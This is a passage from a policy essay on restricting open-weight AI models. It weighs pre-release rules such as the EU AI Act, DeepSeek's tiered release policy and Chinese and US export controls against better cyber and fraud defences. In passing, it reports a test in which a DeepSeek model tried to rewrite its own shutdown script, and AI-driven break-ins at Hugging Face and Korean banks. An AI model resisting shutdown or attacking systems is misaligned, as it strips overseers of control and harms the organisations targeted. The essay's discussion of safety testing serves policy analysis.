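The first row is the reporting threshold from a 2023 American executive order, since revoked. The middle row divides the roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs by 141 gigabytes per chip. The last row assumes a card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second for 15 minutes, which gives 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, about a billionth of the threshold.

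A threshold of a dozen chips would cover many ordinary start-ups and university groups. Checking every customer's identity seems reasonable for machines that can run the largest models. Inspecting what customers do on those machines would intrude much more on honest users' privacy, and the gain is uncertain because an attack can look like a security test.

None of this affects a model run at home, because the user isn't renting anything. Shops could in theory check who buys powerful graphics cards, but they sell them to millions of gamers, and millions more people already own one.

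### The objections

Intermediaries often act before any court has ruled. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents but had not been convicted of anything. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local payment company to resume the service, but by then the site had lost more than two years of card donations.

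Courts can't practically rule on each of 34,000 models. The Digital Services Act offers a compromise for hubs by generally requiring platforms to give uploaders reasons for a removal and a way to appeal it. The act places no such duty on payment firms, which have the most power over whether a hub survives.

Payment firms also serve some harmful businesses and refuse some legal ones. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that Stripe processed payments for sites that made sexual images of people without their consent, while refusing legal adult businesses. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how similar pressure on Itch.io, a shop for independent games, affected artists. Civitai's ban covered harmless pictures of public figures, so it removed material for satire too. A payment firm earns little from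 any one controversial customer, so dropping them all is cheaper than judging each case.

Authoritarian governments can use the same pressure. In September 2021, just as an election began in Russia, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Local employees give a government leverage over a company, whether that government is Germany's or Russia's. Companies can reduce the harm by limiting a removal to the country that demanded it and publishing the demand, but users in that country still lose the app.

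The last objection is that offenders will move to less cooperative hosts, and some of Civitai's users did. But most of what they shared was useful to them because it was easy to find, and a hub large enough to be easy to find usually needs card payments, advertisers or investors. Private channels and file-sharing networks don't need these, so pressure on hubs works best against casual users. It does much less against someone obsessed with one woman, who can train a model on her photographs at home instead of finding one on a hub.

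## Can rules before release and better defences do what enforcement cannot?

Rules before release and better defences can do only part of what enforcement cannot. The rules can delay offenders' access to a powerful model, and better defences can make an attack harder whatever model the attacker uses. But a delay works only if other leading developers also wait, and most defences protect computers and bank accounts, not people whose faces appear in fake sexual images.

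Nobody can recall published weights. Police can still act against sellers, servers and stolen money, but the other ways to limit the harm are to act before publication or to strengthen victims' defences. Rules on publishing weights do not stop an offender who uses a hosted model, whereas fixing a weakness in a victim's network helps whichever of the three routes the offender takes.

### What the EU requires before release

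The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two. Under European Commission guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires some commercial users to negotiate separate terms. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models, some new Chinese licences include this requirement.

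The exemption also ends if a model poses systemic risk, meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Its developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer must also protect the model from theft, though this has little point once the weights are public.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of that total multiplies six operations by the number of weights in use at a time and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For DeepSeek-V3, the basis of the R1 model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is about a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities,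 but only after someone has measured them. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, therefore recommends that the Commission's AI Office test hacking ability itself instead of relying on developers' own reports.

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there, who keeps its documents and answers to regulators. Open-weight models are exempt from this requirement too, unless they pose systemic risk.

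Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall order has little effect once the weights are public. The threat of a fine is more useful before release, and it works only against a developer with money or business in Europe.

### Italy blocked a service, not a file

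People often cite Europe's 2025 actions against DeepSeek as a failure of enforcement. Italy's data protection authority asked the company what it did with users' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China.

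CEPS points out that Italy acted against DeepSeek within 72 hours, but anyone could still download R1's weights, including from Hugging Face. CEPS goes too far in taking this as evidence of how little the Act's representative requirement can achieve, because the regulators were enforcing privacy law. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek no data, so the Italian complaint didn't apply to the weights.

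The case does show how differently an order can affect a service and a downloaded file. A regulator can act on a service's operator, its app store page and its connection to users. A downloaded file runs without any of these, and even an order to Hugging Face would have left every existing copy of R1 working.

### Staged and conditional release

In a staged release, a developer might first give a model to selected testers, then offer it as a hosted service, and only later publish the weights. A conditional release adds tests that the model must pass before the next stage.

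In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it worried people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published four versions of increasing size over nine months. In August, three months before OpenAI released the largest version, two researchers from Brown University published their own reconstruction of it. Few people could afford to reproduce a frontier model today, but a rival laboratory can match its abilities within months, so staged release still provides only a limited delay.

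Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish model weights only if they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Government safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and test methods. No common standard exists yet, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

DeepSeek has adopted a version of this idea. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy that the company published on 3 December. The policy requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, and it rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

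| Level | Ability in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Analysis of critical dangers, measures to reduce them, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the critical level |

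DeepSeek will turn off its hosted service's filters when it tests any model it plans to publish, since those filters don't come with the weights. In a recent test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with filters and 40% without them. But an offender can also train away the model's refusals, so a realistic test would do the same, as OpenAI did in 2025 before it published gpt-oss.

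Comparing each release with other models also lets the least cautious developer gradually loosen the rule for DeepSeek. If an offender can already download a stronger hacking model, publishing a weaker one adds little danger, so the light L1 check makes sense for one release at a time. But whenever any developer publishes a more capable model, DeepSeek can publish more without extra approval.

DeepSeek also judges itself. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee has at least seven members, from departments including management, safety, law and product, and invites outside experts when necessary. The policy sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full safety analysis of the strongest models. The policy is still a real change for a company that has usually published its weights under a very permissive licence.

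### What if one country doesn't join?

Restrictions on publishing weights that covered only Western developers would achieve little, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and offenders could keep using them. If only Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, offenders would wait about 84 days longer for each new advance, assuming the best American open-weight model stayed 177 days behind hosted models, compared with 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

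China hasn't stopped open-weight releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted in August that President Xi Jinping had called for both open source and secure, controllable AI in the same speech. Officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

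On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies must register such exports while the ministry finishes the list. The rules do not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the limits for large models include more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds the size limit, with about three trillion weights, but its developer still published it in November.

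A ministry spokesperson said the proposal was partly meant to prevent misuse, and named AI that generates malicious code as a technology whose export China would ban. But the spokesperson also promised near-immediate automatic licences for publishing AI technology as open source. Automatic licensing doesn't test whether a technology is safe, but it would show the government what a company plans to publish, and the system would let Beijing block a release later. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a commentary in Singapore's *The Straits Times*, interprets the proposal as a signal of that power.

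American policy has been stricter about hosted models, which a company can still monitor and switch off after release, than about open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both off worldwide. In August the White House told companies about a voluntary system for testing the most capable hacking models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the system initially left out American open-weight models.

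The US government has mostly treated Chinese open-weight models as a problem of dependence and copying. By mid-October it had neither banned them nor added more of their developers to its Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The list restricts what American firms can supply to the foreign companies on it. Z.ai was still able to publish GLM-5.2 after it was listed.

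ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the administration has also considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. That might change which models a travel company buys, but criminals won't comply with a disclosure rule.

### The case against restriction

Open weights let researchers study a model directly and let small companies adapt one cheaply. Özcan and colleagues admit that few studies measure the economic benefit of advanced open-weight models, and rely instead on estimates for open-source software and open science. Restrictions on open weights would also help companies that sell hosted models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who says leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban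 every three to five months.

The argument that open-weight models give users independence has been stronger since June, when Anthropic switched off its two models and customers in Europe lost them because of an American decision in which they had no say. Nobody can withdraw a model from a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines. This makes open-weight models dependable for a hospital or a foreign government, but also hard to police.

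The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days, and none of its sensitive data had to leave the company.

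Hugging Face has an interest in open models, since it distributes them, but the example is still persuasive. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only in June, so a rule delaying publication by three months would have left Hugging Face with an older model. Companies that host their models could fix this problem by approving defenders in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for some, but the companies choose whom to approve. CEPS complains that the EU's own cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

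Openness helps attackers in the same way. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms within days in late September and early October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

In an article for the think tank CEPA, Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, argues that sophisticated attackers will get capable models regardless of the law, so policy should ensure that defenders have them too. He accepts that restrictions may delay attackers. How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do with the time.

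### What better defences have achieved

Faster patching (installing security fixes) has the most obvious benefits. The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 exploited a weakness for which Microsoft had published a fix 59 days earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation in England had not installed the fix or was using an unsupported version of Windows.

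Organisations are still slow to fix weaknesses. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that they took about 55 days to fix half of those that criminals were known to be exploiting, and 8% were still open after a year. A three-month delay before a developer publishes a model's weights could therefore be quite valuable if defenders get the model first and use it to find weaknesses. The delay would be too short for the slowest organisations.

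Deadlines help get software weaknesses fixed faster. Since 2021 the American government has set its civilian agencies deadlines, usually of a few weeks, for fixing weaknesses that attackers are known to have exploited. Its cybersecurity agency later reported that, on systems exposed to the internet, agencies fixed these weaknesses 36 days faster than others. This measures the speed of repair, not the number of break-ins prevented.

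AI is making patching more urgent and more laborious. A published fix can help attackers target people who haven't installed it, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. In July, Uren reports, the developers of Linux's core disclosed 442 weaknesses in three days, probably because AI tools had found many of them. Fixing them leaves attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit, but only on systems where someone installs the fixes.

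Secure defaults avoid that problem by protecting people who do nothing. In 2021 Google automatically turned on a second login step for more than 150 million people and reported that break-ins to their accounts fell by half. Microsoft began blocking macros (small programs inside documents) in files from the internet. The security firm Proofpoint found that criminals' use of attachments with macros fell by 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, as Microsoft announced and introduced the change. But defences cause displacement too, and criminals' use of other file types, such as disk images, rose by nearly 175%.

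Banks can stop a fraud even after the criminal has deceived the victim. According to the trade body UK Finance, British banks blocked £1.45 billion of unauthorised payments in 2024, about two-thirds of what thieves attempted. Losses from tricking customers into sending money themselves fell 23%, from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024. Banks had introduced more checks on whether the account name matched the intended recipient, and from October 2024 they had to refund most victims, which gave them more reason to look for fraud.

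Criminals gained access to good AI writing tools during the same years, but better-written scams did not overwhelm the banks' controls. The figures can't isolate the effect of the tools or the controls, and losses rose again by 12% in the first half of 2025.

Patching also can't stop someone who logs in with a stolen password. In July 2026 a hacker used valid login details to enter Romania's land registry, tried and failed to extort it, then wiped its database and backups. Property sales stopped across the country. A second login step might have kept the hacker out, and a backup disconnected from the network would have survived.

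### When there is nothing to patch

A woman cannot update software to stop a classmate from making a sexual deepfake of her. She could remove her photographs from the internet, but she would have to withdraw from public life, and the classmate could still take another picture. Services such as StopNCII let a victim create a digital fingerprint of an image so that participating websites can block copies. This helps only once the victim has the image, and it does not block new fakes, which have different fingerprints.

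Developers can do more before release, for example by removing sexual images and pictures of children from the training data. Stability AI filtered out much of the sexual material when it trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but many users objected and kept using the earlier version, which they had already downloaded. Users could also train the new model further to add back what the filter had removed. Filtering works best if a developer does it from the first release, which is no longer possible for today's image models.

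DeepSeek's four risk areas don't include sexual images, and neither the Chinese nor the American measures on open release focus on them. For this kind of misuse, criminal law and pressure on hubs, app stores and websites will probably remain more useful than release tests for language models or better network security.

### A few developers or millions of victims

| | Rules before release | Better defences |
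|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | A few developers and their governments | Millions of organisations, or the software firms and banks that serve them |
| If one refuses | Offenders everywhere can use that developer's model | Mainly that organisation and its customers are at risk |
| Models already published | No effect | Protection against these too |
| Main cost | Lawful users wait for a model or never get it | Money, staff time and some disruption |

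Rules before release depend on every developer of the best models complying, because once one developer publishes a model, any offender can download it. They look easier because so few companies can train such models. Better defences don't need everyone to take part. A hospital that repairs a weakness is safer even if others don't, although attackers may then concentrate on those that haven't. Defence can therefore start without China, the United States or anyone else signing an agreement.

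The weakness of relying on better defences is that the organisations with the least money often have the most to repair. A small clinic may have no security staff to act on advice to patch faster. Governments can achieve more by requiring software firms to ship secure settings and banks to share the cost of fraud, because these companies already make decisions for millions of people. This approach also needs a fairly small number of companies to agree, but a single company can protect its own customers even if its competitors do nothing.
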